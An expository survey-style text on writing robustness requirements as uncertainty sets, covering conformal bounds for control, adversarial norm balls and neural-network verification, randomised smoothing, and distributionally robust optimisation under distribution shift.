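Hsu and Tsukamoto use conformal prediction to control systems whose equations are unknown. For each recorded run, they take the largest difference between a learned model and the real system. They use conformal prediction to compute a bound from these differences. The bound covers a whole run, which avoids the problem of checking the motor at ten frequencies. They design a controller that tolerates any model error up to that bound, and test such controllers in simulations of four standard problems.

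Exchangeability is harder to defend here, because a new controller may steer the system through states that are rare in the recorded runs. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume it holds, and point to a weighted version of the method for cases where it doesn't. This version gives more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new one. Swapping the new case with a recorded one changes the probabilities by some amount, and the guarantee falls by the weighted average of these amounts. If that average is 0.03, a guarantee of 95% falls to about 92%. But calculating the reduction requires knowing how much conditions have changed.

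### Learning the set from recorded runs

A method published by Lützow and colleagues in November 2026 fits an uncertainty set to an existing model. The engineer lists the ways reality might deviate from the model, such as an unknown starting position, a disturbance or sensor noise. A linear program then finds the smallest limits on these deviations that let the model reproduce every recorded run.

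The scenario formulas apply, with *d* as the number of limits. For a simulated pendulum with five limits, 500 runs are enough to show, with a chance of error below one in a million, that a new run has at least a 95% probability of fitting the set. Raising that probability to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. A set with more limits needs more data for the same guarantee. For an industrial robot arm, setting a separate limit for every possible deviation would have required at least 24, and 200 runs would then guarantee an average coverage of only 88%. Lützow and colleagues reduced the number to seven, which raises the guarantee to about 97%, but they had to decide which deviations to leave out.

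The size of the set is not the only consideration when fitting a model to recorded runs, because a run can fit in two senses. The weaker sense requires only that each measurement lie within the range the model allows at that moment, while the stronger requires that the model be able to produce the whole sequence of measurements. For pendulum models, both senses gave sets of nearly the same size, but models fitted in the weaker sense could reproduce none of the new runs as sequences, while those fitted in the stronger sense reproduced 98%. The weaker sense is enough for a requirement that the pendulum never passes a certain angle, but not for one about the order of events.

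In tests on a simulated quadrotor drone with 200 runs, the method covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions. Two alternatives that set the final size by conformal prediction fell below 90%, one in up to 12 repetitions and the other in up to 16. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to conformal prediction because it used only 12 of the 200 runs for calibration, the fewest that give the same average guarantee. None of these guarantees holds if operating conditions change, as Lützow and colleagues note about their own.

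### Designs that fit the set too closely

A good set can still lead to a fragile design if the design exploits the set's limits. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025) show this in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* with a plan for two periods, each with a forecast of 2 units of renewable power. The set allows each forecast to be wrong by at most 1 unit, and the two errors to add up to at most 1 in size. A fixed plan has to allow for a shortfall of 1 in either period, so it commits only 1 unit in each, or 2 in total. An adaptive plan divides the power once the amount available is known. In each period it gives one user 1 unit and the other 1 + *u*, where *u* is the forecast error, which guarantees a total of at least 3 over the two periods.

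If *u* is −1.5, which is outside the set, the adaptive plan gives the second user −0.5 units, which is impossible. The fixed plan still works but must import half a unit at a high price. Zhu and Bertsimas compare the adaptive plan's failure to overfitting in machine learning, where a flexible model matches its training data closely but does badly on new data.

They fix this by using different sets for different constraints. They keep the smaller set for shortages, which imports can cover, and use a set twice as large for negative allocations, which nothing can make up for. The best plan then gives each user 1 + *u*/2. It still guarantees 3 units within the smaller set, and it remains possible even with no renewable power. The added robustness doesn't lower the guarantee here, but the example is tiny and doesn't show how often real plans have this fault or how much fixing it would lower their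 guarantees. Zhu and Bertsimas also recommend testing every design on conditions beyond its set.

### How much uncertainty a design can tolerate

When people can't agree on the right set, it may be easier to choose the required performance first and then find the largest set that allows it. With a gain of 5, the camera keeps slow swaying below 25% for any delay below 0.31 seconds, at which point it becomes unstable. If the loop must also never more than double a disturbance at any frequency, the limit drops to 0.14 seconds. The engineers then only have to decide whether the real delay could exceed 0.14 seconds, which is easier than finding its exact maximum.

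A system with several kinds of uncertainty usually has no single largest uncertainty set. Li's *On Quantifying Tolerable Closed-Loop Uncertainty in Frequency Domain* studies a controller for the X-29, using separate weights for unmodelled fast dynamics, actuator errors and sensor errors. With the original weights, μ was well below 1, especially at high frequencies, so the controller could tolerate more uncertainty than its designer had assumed. Li's method enlarges the weights while keeping μ at or below 1, but the user first has to specify which weights should grow most, and at which frequencies. In one calculation, Li held the actuator error at 1% and the sensor error at 3% and enlarged only the weight for unmodelled dynamics. When all three weights can grow, the method may stop at a set that is not the largest possible. Tolerating more of one kind of error may also mean tolerating less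 of another, so whoever writes the requirement has to decide which errors matter most.

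## Adversarial requirements as sets of input changes

The standard requirement in research on adversarial examples already has the form that control engineers use. Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an input that it labels correctly. The requirement is

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is a change to the input *x*, and its norm ‖δ‖ measures its size. The uncertainty set contains the inputs within ε of *x*, and researchers call it a norm ball. The classifier's robustness margin at *x* is the size of the smallest δ that changes the label.

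The two common norms are L∞, the largest change in any single value, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For small photographs, researchers usually choose L∞ with ε = 8/255. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this ε lets every value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range, independently of the others. A value of 128 can become any of the 17 whole numbers from 120 to 136. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so it can have up to 17³⁰⁷² altered copies (a number with 3,780 digits), which is too many to test individually.

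This requirement is local, because it covers the neighbourhood of one image. To describe a whole classifier, researchers report its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly at every point in the ball around the image. This measure takes the worst case over changes to each image and then averages over images, so a classifier with 70% robust accuracy could fail the requirement on every picture of a cat.

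### ACAS Xu and global properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to do its job. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

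*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. One concerns an aircraft approaching head-on, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The two aircraft are flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in these ranges. The set isn't centred on a sample input, and each limit has a physical meaning that a pilot can question. For example, these aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting, and a proof of the property can't show that the network gave its advice in time.

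Verifiers, the programs that try to prove such properties, compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per case. In the original work, some cases took days and others never finished.

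### Proof by bounds and branching

The best verifiers calculate how much a network's outputs can change as its inputs vary over the whole set. In an invented network, the input *x* lies between −1 and 1 and feeds two neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). The output, *y* = 1.5 − *a* − *b*, is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so the network chooses the correct label when *y* is above zero.

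The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron in turn. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove that the requirement holds, although *y* never falls below 0.5. The calculation is conservative because it allows *a* and *b* to both equal 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once.

Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range, *a* is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These limits add to 1 for every *x*, so *y* is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

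In larger networks, even linear bounds are often too loose, so the verifier branches, splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If *x* is at least 0, then *b* is 0 and *y* is at least 0.5. When *x* is negative, *a* is 0 instead, and *y* is still at least 0.5. With this split, plain intervals are enough. In a large network, the verifier usually splits on whether a particular neuron is active. It drops each case it can prove and stops if it finds a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every split, so 30 undecided neurons could produce more than a billion.

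The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. Smaller networks can also be difficult. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 cases at an ε of 1/255. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, it found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any of the 45.

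A verifier's chance of settling a buyer's own case may differ from 94%, because the people who propose the problems often remove the easy ones and choose the time limits. Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but it gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark has almost no cases with known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that can be checked.

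### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and has the network classify each copy. The most common label is the answer. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability *p*, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

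*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326, and the certified radius *R* is about 1.16.

In the proof, an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*. All the noisy copies move with it, and some may cross into a region where the network gives another label. The original label loses the most votes if the boundary of its region is flat and at right angles to the move. Its share of the votes is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which in this example is 91% after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1, and 50% after a move of 1.16. The label loses fewer votes with any other boundary, so it keeps its majority for any move shorter than 1.16.

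In practice nobody knows *p* exactly. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.989, which lowers *R* slightly to about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified *R* is only about 1.9. More noise increases *R* for a given *p*, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Noise with σ = 0.5 is already very heavy, since pixel values range from 0 for black to 1 for white.

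An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who spreads a change evenly across them, within an L2 radius of 1.16, can move each value by only three quarters of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The corners of the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255 are at an L2 distance of 12.2 from the original image. But the L2 ball of radius 1.16 allows a single colour value to change from 0 to 255, which the L∞ ball forbids. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly labelled within an L2 radius of 0.5.

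### Testing by attack

Most published robustness figures come from attacks. A typical attack calculates how each pixel value affects the classifier's scores, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, reduces any total change larger than ε to ε, and repeats. If the attack succeeds, the size of the change is an upper limit on the margin, while a proof that no change up to a given size can succeed gives a lower limit. Control engineers also calculate upper and lower limits for μ.

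An attack may fail only because it is too weak. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this on 50 images. One classifier labels 92% of them correctly without an attack, 58% under a simple attack, and 52% under two stronger ones. *RobustBench* therefore tests every classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because researchers often measured robustness badly, and its fixed settings and varied attacks help prevent this. *RobustBench* also accepts stronger attacks designed for a particular classifier, and restricts defences that mainly make attacks harder to run, such as those that add random steps inside the classifier.

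The table compares the leading *RobustBench* results with the most provably robust network at 8/255 in one set of VNN-COMP problems.

| Images and ε | Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | Attack |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | Attack |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained for easy proof | 57.19% | 35.49% | Proof |
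| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% | Attack |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% | Attack |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. A classifier from October 2020 reached 65.87%, and one from 2024 reached 73.71%. The 2024 classifier was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June.

Most of the gap between 73.71% and 35.49% comes from the provable network itself, because training that keeps the bounds tight also makes the network much less accurate. Weak verification accounts for little of the gap. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of images for this network, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. Buyers who want a proof of robustness currently have to accept a much less accurate classifier than buyers who settle for evidence from attacks.

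Robust classifiers lose some ordinary accuracy even when their robustness is not proved. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares them with ordinary classifiers of the same design and finds losses of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The table shows a loss of only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, but the ordinary classifier there is a much smaller network than the robust one.

### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

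All these figures depend on the norm ball being a sensible uncertainty set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker has to start from a given image and may change it only imperceptibly, and found few convincing ones. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and one who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or pick a different picture, as long as the audience still gets the content.

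One proposal is to start from the attacker's goals and options. In some settings the attacker must preserve the content of an image, in others the result only has to avoid suspicion, and sometimes the attacker can use any input. An attacker with a free choice of images doesn't need to alter one and can look for images that the classifier already gets wrong. On this measure, the top CIFAR-10 classifier does slightly worse than the undefended one, misclassifying 6.3% of ordinary images compared with 5.2%.

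Robustness within one norm ball also transfers poorly to other sets of input changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 classifiers and reports an average gap of 23.5 points between robustness under a single norm and robustness under the worst of several norms.

Fog has an even larger effect. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended classifier was right 74.4% of the time, while three trained to resist L∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog changes large areas of an image by far more than 8 levels, so it lies well outside the ball. Fog is an unfavourable example for these classifiers, though, because adversarial training helps on average over a wider range of corruptions, including noise and blur. One L∞-trained classifier averages 82.8% on that range, against 73.5% for the undefended one. The best score,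 92.8%, comes from a classifier developed to handle unfamiliar conditions in general.

### Sets with a physical cause

A requirement can limit whatever causes the pixels to change, instead of limiting the change in each pixel. Moving a sign with black digits on a white background sideways by one pixel can change values at the edges of the digits by 255 levels, so this tiny movement is a huge change in the L∞ norm. A set such as "every tilt up to 20 degrees" contains many images far outside the L∞ ball and leaves out nearly all of those inside it.

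Such sets usually have few dimensions, which makes them much easier to search. A tester could try tilts from −20 to 20 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees, each at 50 densities of fog, for a total of 20,050 images per sign. This would not prove anything about the tilts between the steps, but it would leave far smaller gaps than any search of 3,072 separate values.

Proof is harder, because most verifiers take a separate range for each input. One set of VNN-COMP problems concerns a camera that moves in a room. Its designers calculated the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and gave the verifiers the resulting box. The box also contains images that no camera position could produce, just as the disc around a control engineer's nominal model contains errors that no delay could cause. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements were of the order of a hundredth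 of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, too small for a moving robot to rely on the guarantees.

Another approach is to train a network to generate the changed images and then verify it together with the classifier. The VNN-COMP problems of this kind use slanted handwritten digits. The leading tools settled all 72, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. These proofs cover the slanted digits that the generator produces, and checking whether real handwriting looks like them requires real samples.

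The same difficulty affects sentences. For one set of problems, researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists for that sentence. Of 1,080 boxes, 418 were safe and 662 contained a counterexample. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, so they don't necessarily reveal a fault that a user could encounter.

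### Different limits for different measurements

Equal limits on every input make even less sense for a robot than for an image, because a robot's inputs have different units. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, November 2026) shows this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's policy, the learned rule that turns measurements into movements, normally earns a total reward of about 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's measured angle makes no real difference, but adding 0.4 to its measured rate of rotation cuts the reward to 415.

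Chen and colleagues let the user choose a tolerated loss of reward, β, and calculate a separate limit for each measurement at each moment. They look for the largest limits, added together and averaged over the states the robot visits, that keep the expected loss under the worst attack below β. An exact solution is impractical, partly because an attack changes which states the robot visits. They therefore approximate the loss with a quadratic formula that penalises large changes in the robot's behaviour. The limit for measurement *i* is then

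*r*ᵢ = (κ − |*g*ᵢ|)/*M*ᵢ.

Here *g*ᵢ is the immediate effect of a small error in that measurement, *M*ᵢ reflects how quickly the harm grows as the error gets larger, and κ is a constant that increases with β. For example, the robot gets tighter limits when it is about to fall than when it is stable.

The advantage of β is that its meaning varies less from one policy to another. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary policy lost 399 of its 422 points under an L∞ limit of 0.2, while a policy trained to resist attacks lost only 12 of 349. With the new sets and β = 40, the ordinary policy lost 34 points and the resistant one lost 22. In 77% of 48 tests, none of the four attacks tried caused a loss greater than β. The largest losses were about three times β, and a stronger attack might have caused larger ones.

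β also applies to discounted reward, in which each step counts 1% less than the one before, so a reward 300 steps ahead counts for only 5%. This can hide serious failures. One Hopper policy stayed within its β of 40 while its total reward fell from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using average reward instead.

Sets of this kind are more useful as measurements than as requirements. The method calculates each set from the policy's weaknesses, so a fragile policy gets a small set and could pass a test on it as easily as a robust policy passes on a large one. To write a requirement, engineers would have to compare the calculated limits with the errors the robot's real sensors can make.

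### The norm ball as a necessary test

Defenders of norm balls can accept most of this criticism and still keep the test. An attacker who can redraw an image can also change it by 8 levels, so a classifier that fails inside the ball can't be safe against a stronger attacker. The ball is also easy to define and reproduce, and it allows proofs. If researchers can't make classifiers robust in such a simple set, they are unlikely to manage it in a complicated one. Croce and colleagues add that training on norm balls has had other benefits, including resistance to some changes not used in training.

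This argument works only if the real uncertainty set contains the ball. It does when an attacker can edit the file that a classifier receives, as with pictures uploaded to a website. It may not when the only threats are weather and dirt, since the changes fog makes to an image's 3,072 values aren't chosen to do the most harm. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scores 0% inside the ball and 74.4% in heavy fog, so a buyer who cares only about fog but requires robustness in the ball would reject it in favour of one that does worse in fog. Even where there is an attacker, passing is not sufficient, partly because a classifier can pass by ignoring small changes that alter the correct answer. A requirement for an upload filter could therefore include the ball alongside crops, borders and rotations, with a separate threshold for each.

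## Distribution-shift requirements as sets of distributions

A norm ball describes what can happen to a single input. A requirement for distribution shift has to cover a set of probability distributions instead, like the speech recogniser's mixtures with between 20% and 80% women. Let *P* be the distribution of the test data and *A* an ambiguity set, which is an uncertainty set whose members are distributions. The requirement is

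error rate under *Q* ≤ *t* for every *Q* in *A*.

The matching training method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst average loss over *A* instead of the average loss on the training data.

Suppose an app classifies photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. It is wrong for 5% of its users, and the buyer will accept an error rate of up to 10%.

### Changing how often each case occurs

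The buyer might require the app to work even if any subgroup with at least 20% of the users becomes the whole population. Suppose the app is wrong for 50 out of 1,000 users. The worst subgroup of 200 contains all 50, so its error rate is 50/200 = 25%. In general, the worst error rate is the average error rate divided by the minimum share, capped at 100%.

Another option is to limit the distance between *Q* and *P*. An f-divergence measures this distance from the ratio between each case's new and old probability. For the chi-squared divergence, one subtracts 1 from each ratio, squares the result and averages over *P*. If *p* is the error rate and ρ the radius of the ball, the worst error is

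*p* + √(ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)) = 5% + √(0.1 × 0.0475) ≈ 11.9%

for a radius of 0.1. In this worst case, the photos that the app gets wrong become 2.4 times as common and the others about 7% rarer. The number 0.0475 is the variance of the errors. Training over a small ball of this kind is roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on variance, a result that Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, trace to work from 2021.

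A radius is ambiguous unless the divergence formula is given, because some authors halve the chi-squared divergence, and a radius of 0.1 then allows an error of 14.7%. A buyer also can't convert between a set of subgroups and a chi-squared ball. A subgroup containing 20% of the population has a chi-squared divergence of 4 from the whole population, but a ball of radius 4 also contains distributions with an error of 48.6%.

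Both worst-case figures depend only on the app's average error. Every classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has a worst error of 25% over the subgroups and 11.9% over the ball. A limit of 11.9% within a chi-squared radius of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to a limit of 5% on the test data, and testing it gives the buyer no new information. Training can have the same problem. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 result that, under suitable assumptions, some classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball also has the lowest ordinary error. The sets are more informative when mistakes are weighted differently. If a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, two apps with the same average loss can have different worst cases.

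### Moving the inputs

Reweighting can't represent the shift caused by a new phone that makes every photo slightly bluer, because none of the new photos occurred before. The chi-squared divergence is infinite even if the tint is faint. A Wasserstein ball instead limits how far probability mass has to move to turn *P* into *Q*.

Finding the worst error in such a ball requires the distance from each photo to the nearest altered version that the app would get wrong. Suppose this distance is 0.2 for 10% of the photos, 0.5 for another 20%, and at least 1 for the rest, apart from the 5% that the app already gets wrong. If photos may move by 0.05 on average, the worst *Q* moves the photos with the shortest distances first. Moving the first 10% uses 0.02 of the average, and the remaining 0.03 is enough to move another 6% by 0.5. The error rate rises to 5 + 10 + 6 = 21%. If the limit of 0.05 applies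 to each photo separately, no photo can move far enough to cause a new error, and the error rate stays at 5%. Le and colleagues point out that this per-photo limit is the usual requirement for adversarial examples, so norm balls are a special case of Wasserstein balls.

These results depend on the individual classifier, but measuring the distances exactly is hard for neural networks. An upper bound is easier to compute if the loss changes gradually. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most *L*, then moving the inputs by an average of ρ raises the average loss by at most *L*ρ. For example, if the average loss starts at 0.20, *L* is 2 and ρ is 0.05, the average loss after the shift is at most 0.30. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) turns such a bound into a certificate by taking *L* from the bounds that neural-network verifiers compute. It assumes covariate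 shift, so the relation between inputs and answers has to stay the same.

A bound on the loss can still allow a high error rate. Le and colleagues prove that common training losses can rank a classifier that is almost always wrong under shift above one that is always right. Suppose there are two labels, and one classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 50.1%. Another gives it 49.9% in 98% of cases and 99.9% in the rest. The first is always right and the second is wrong 98% of the time, but the second has the lower average cross-entropy loss (0.681 against 0.691). A requirement should therefore state its threshold as an error rate, even if developers train with another loss.

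### Holding some probabilities fixed

All the sets so far allow changes that depend on the classifier's mistakes. A covariate-shift set is narrower because it allows only the mix of inputs to change. This restriction hardly helps if the photo determines the correct label, since a subgroup can still consist of exactly the photos that the app gets wrong. It helps more if the subgroups can depend only on a few recorded facts.

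Suppose the app is wrong for 2% of users under 70 and 32% of older users, who make up 10% of the total. The average error rate is still 5%. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes the common concern in research on distribution shift that a strong average can mask weak performance on a minority. If only the mix of ages can change, the worst subgroup with 20% of the users contains all the older users and an equal number of users under 70, and its error rate is 17%.

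A parametric set is narrower still. It specifies a factor that may change and limits the change, for example by keeping the share of users over 70 between 5% and 20%. The worst error is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 32% = 8%, and the app passes.

| Ambiguity set | Practical question | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Any subgroup of at least 20% | How badly could the app serve a sizeable group, whoever is in it? | 25% |
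| Chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 | What could a moderate change in the mix of cases do, if nobody knows what kind? | 11.9% |
| Wasserstein ball, average movement 0.05 | What if new phones or lighting alter the photos? | 21% |
| Subgroups of at least 20%, by age only | What if the app moves to a market with a different age profile? | 17% |
| Share over 70 between 5% and 20% | What if the customer base ages within the forecast range? | 8% |

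Only one row meets the 10% threshold, even though every row uses the same app and test data. A buyer therefore has to choose the question before looking at the results.

### The smallest shift that breaks the threshold

A supplier who doesn't know how large the shift will be can report a margin, the smallest shift at which the error reaches a given limit. The app's worst-case error reaches 10% in a subgroup with half the users, or at a chi-squared radius of 0.05²/0.0475 = 0.053.

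In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) propose a margin from 0 to 1, developed for statistical findings. It is based on the smallest change in the distribution that brings a quantity of interest, such as a positive treatment effect, to zero. They measure the change from *P* to *Q* with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another f-divergence, which is the average of ln(*Q*/*P*) over *Q*. The s-value is *e*^(−KL) for that smallest change. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift can bring the quantity to zero, and 0 means that no permitted shift can.

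To apply this to a requirement, one subtracts the threshold from the error rate. For the app, the smallest divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95) = 0.021,

which gives an s-value of 0.98. For other kinds of loss, Gupta and Rothenhäusler reduce the search over all distributions to a search for one number, the λ that minimises the average of *e*^(λ*Z*), where *Z* is the loss minus the threshold.

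Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but add that any cut-off should depend on the expected shifts. Their rule doesn't carry over to error rates. With an average error of 5%, the s-value stays above 0.6 until the threshold reaches about 38%, and even a classifier with a 1% error rate has an s-value of 0.87 for a threshold of 10%. S-values are more useful for ranking, which Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect to be their main use.

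They also define directional s-values, which allow only one variable's distribution to change. If only the age mix can change, the app's error reaches 10% when 27% of its users are over 70, and the s-value is 0.89. The 27% is more useful to a buyer than the 0.89, because the buyer can compare it with customer records and monitor it in use. Directional values can also locate a weakness. If the error stayed below 10% in both age groups, no change in the age mix could raise the overall error to 10%, and the s-value for age would be 0.

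Requirements can also avoid a sharp boundary. Li and colleagues study robust satisficing, which limits the average loss under any *Q* to a baseline plus a constant times *Q*'s Wasserstein distance from *P*. With a baseline of 0.22 and a constant of 1, the limit is 0.27 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.72 at a distance of 0.5. In their comparison, DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, while robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size turns out much larger than expected.

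### What natural shifts look like

Natural shifts may not resemble any of these sets. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, such as those between hospitals. It contained images and text but little tabular data of the kind that banks and hospitals use. In 2023, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* still described the effect of shift on tabular data as neglected.

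In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied which kinds of shift make models perform worse. They trained models on five collections of census and traffic data and tested them in other places or years. To separate the causes of the performance loss, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which measures the change in performance over three steps. The first step moves from the source (training) inputs to inputs that are common in both the source and the target (test) data. The second keeps these shared inputs but switches from the source's answers to the target's. The third moves to the target's own inputs. The loss in the second step comes from a change in the relation between inputs and answers, which researchers call a Y|X-shift.

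Liu and colleagues found 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, Y|X-shifts caused more than half of the loss. One model, trained on data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Y|X-shifts accounted for 89% of the difference. A covariate-shift set of any size excludes Y|X-shifts.

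A chi-squared ball could include Puerto Rico's distribution, but the drop in accuracy gives only a lower limit on the radius, which must be at least 0.071 for error to rise from 18.3% to 28.6%. The real distance between California and Puerto Rico is probably much larger, because the populations also differ in ways that don't affect the model's errors. A ball of radius 0.1 would have allowed an error of up to 30.5%, so it would have covered the loss of accuracy even if Puerto Rico lay far outside it.

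The result may not extend to images and text. Liu and colleagues argue that Y|X-shifts are less likely there because people usually label a picture from the picture alone, whereas a census record omits many facts that affect income. The type of shift also varied within their data. When a 2010 model for public health insurance in New York was applied to 2017 data, Y|X-shifts caused only 13% of the 6.4-point drop in performance. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* shows that shifts can also occur together. Its model of customer churn lost substantial accuracy when both the customers and the relation between their data and their behaviour changed.

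### Robust training and certificates in tests

For tabular data, the evidence is mostly against DRO producing models that cope better with real shifts. It should produce such models if those shifts lie in the usual ambiguity sets. Liu and colleagues compared 22 training methods, with 200 settings each, on seven shifts. DRO methods were competitive on three shifts but did worse on the other four. Their performance improved markedly when the researchers chose their settings using data from the target, which a supplier often doesn't have. In a 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extended the study to 45 methods and 172 pairs of distributions and again found robust methods no better than ordinary ones.

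Choosing a better type of model may matter more. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt ran more than 340,000 configurations on eight tabular datasets and found that tree-based models did well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, tree-based models lost about as much accuracy under shift as other models. They did better on the target distribution mainly because they were more accurate before the shift.

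Adding labelled target data helped more reliably. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, and the gain was larger when all 250 came from the groups whose incomes the model predicted worst, such as college graduates in business and education. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts between places, gives a reason: under a Y|X-shift, the source data may contain little information about the target, and reweighting can't add what is missing. This is a practical example of the limits described by the impossibility results for domain adaptation.

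Certificates have had mixed results, and the tests used artificial shifts. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests methods that return a list of possible labels for each image and guarantee how often the list contains the right label. The images came from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Ordinary conformal prediction failed at every level of damage. The method that declined most slowly did so partly because it returned lists too long to be useful. Another method kept its guarantee in one comparison, with lists that typically contained about seven of the 1,000 labels.

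A verifier can also certify far fewer images as a named change gets larger. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, used a verifier on 100 correctly classified images. The verifier certified 76 of them against shearing (slanting the image) of size 0.1, but only 4 at size 0.2. Some of the other 96 may still be robust at size 0.2, because the verifier had a limit of 20 minutes per image.

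### Implausible distributions and missing ones

Critics of generic balls complain that they contain distributions that could never occur and leave out some that probably will. In the mole example, the worst subgroup consists of the 50 users whose photos the app gets wrong and 150 others, but no clinic selects its patients by whether an app will misjudge them. The Wasserstein balls of Le and colleagues do not allow a photo's true label to change as the photo moves. A rise in the share of suspicious moles from 10% to 11% therefore lies outside the ball at any radius, so enlarging a ball adds implausible distributions without necessarily adding the probable ones it left out.

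Researchers often use these balls for mathematical convenience. *DRO with Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) attributes their popularity to smooth objectives and clean dual forms, which replace a search over distributions with a much simpler calculation. Wen and Yang (2026) state the aim more usefully in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, where they say that the distributions in the set should be diverse while staying consistent with the nominal distribution.

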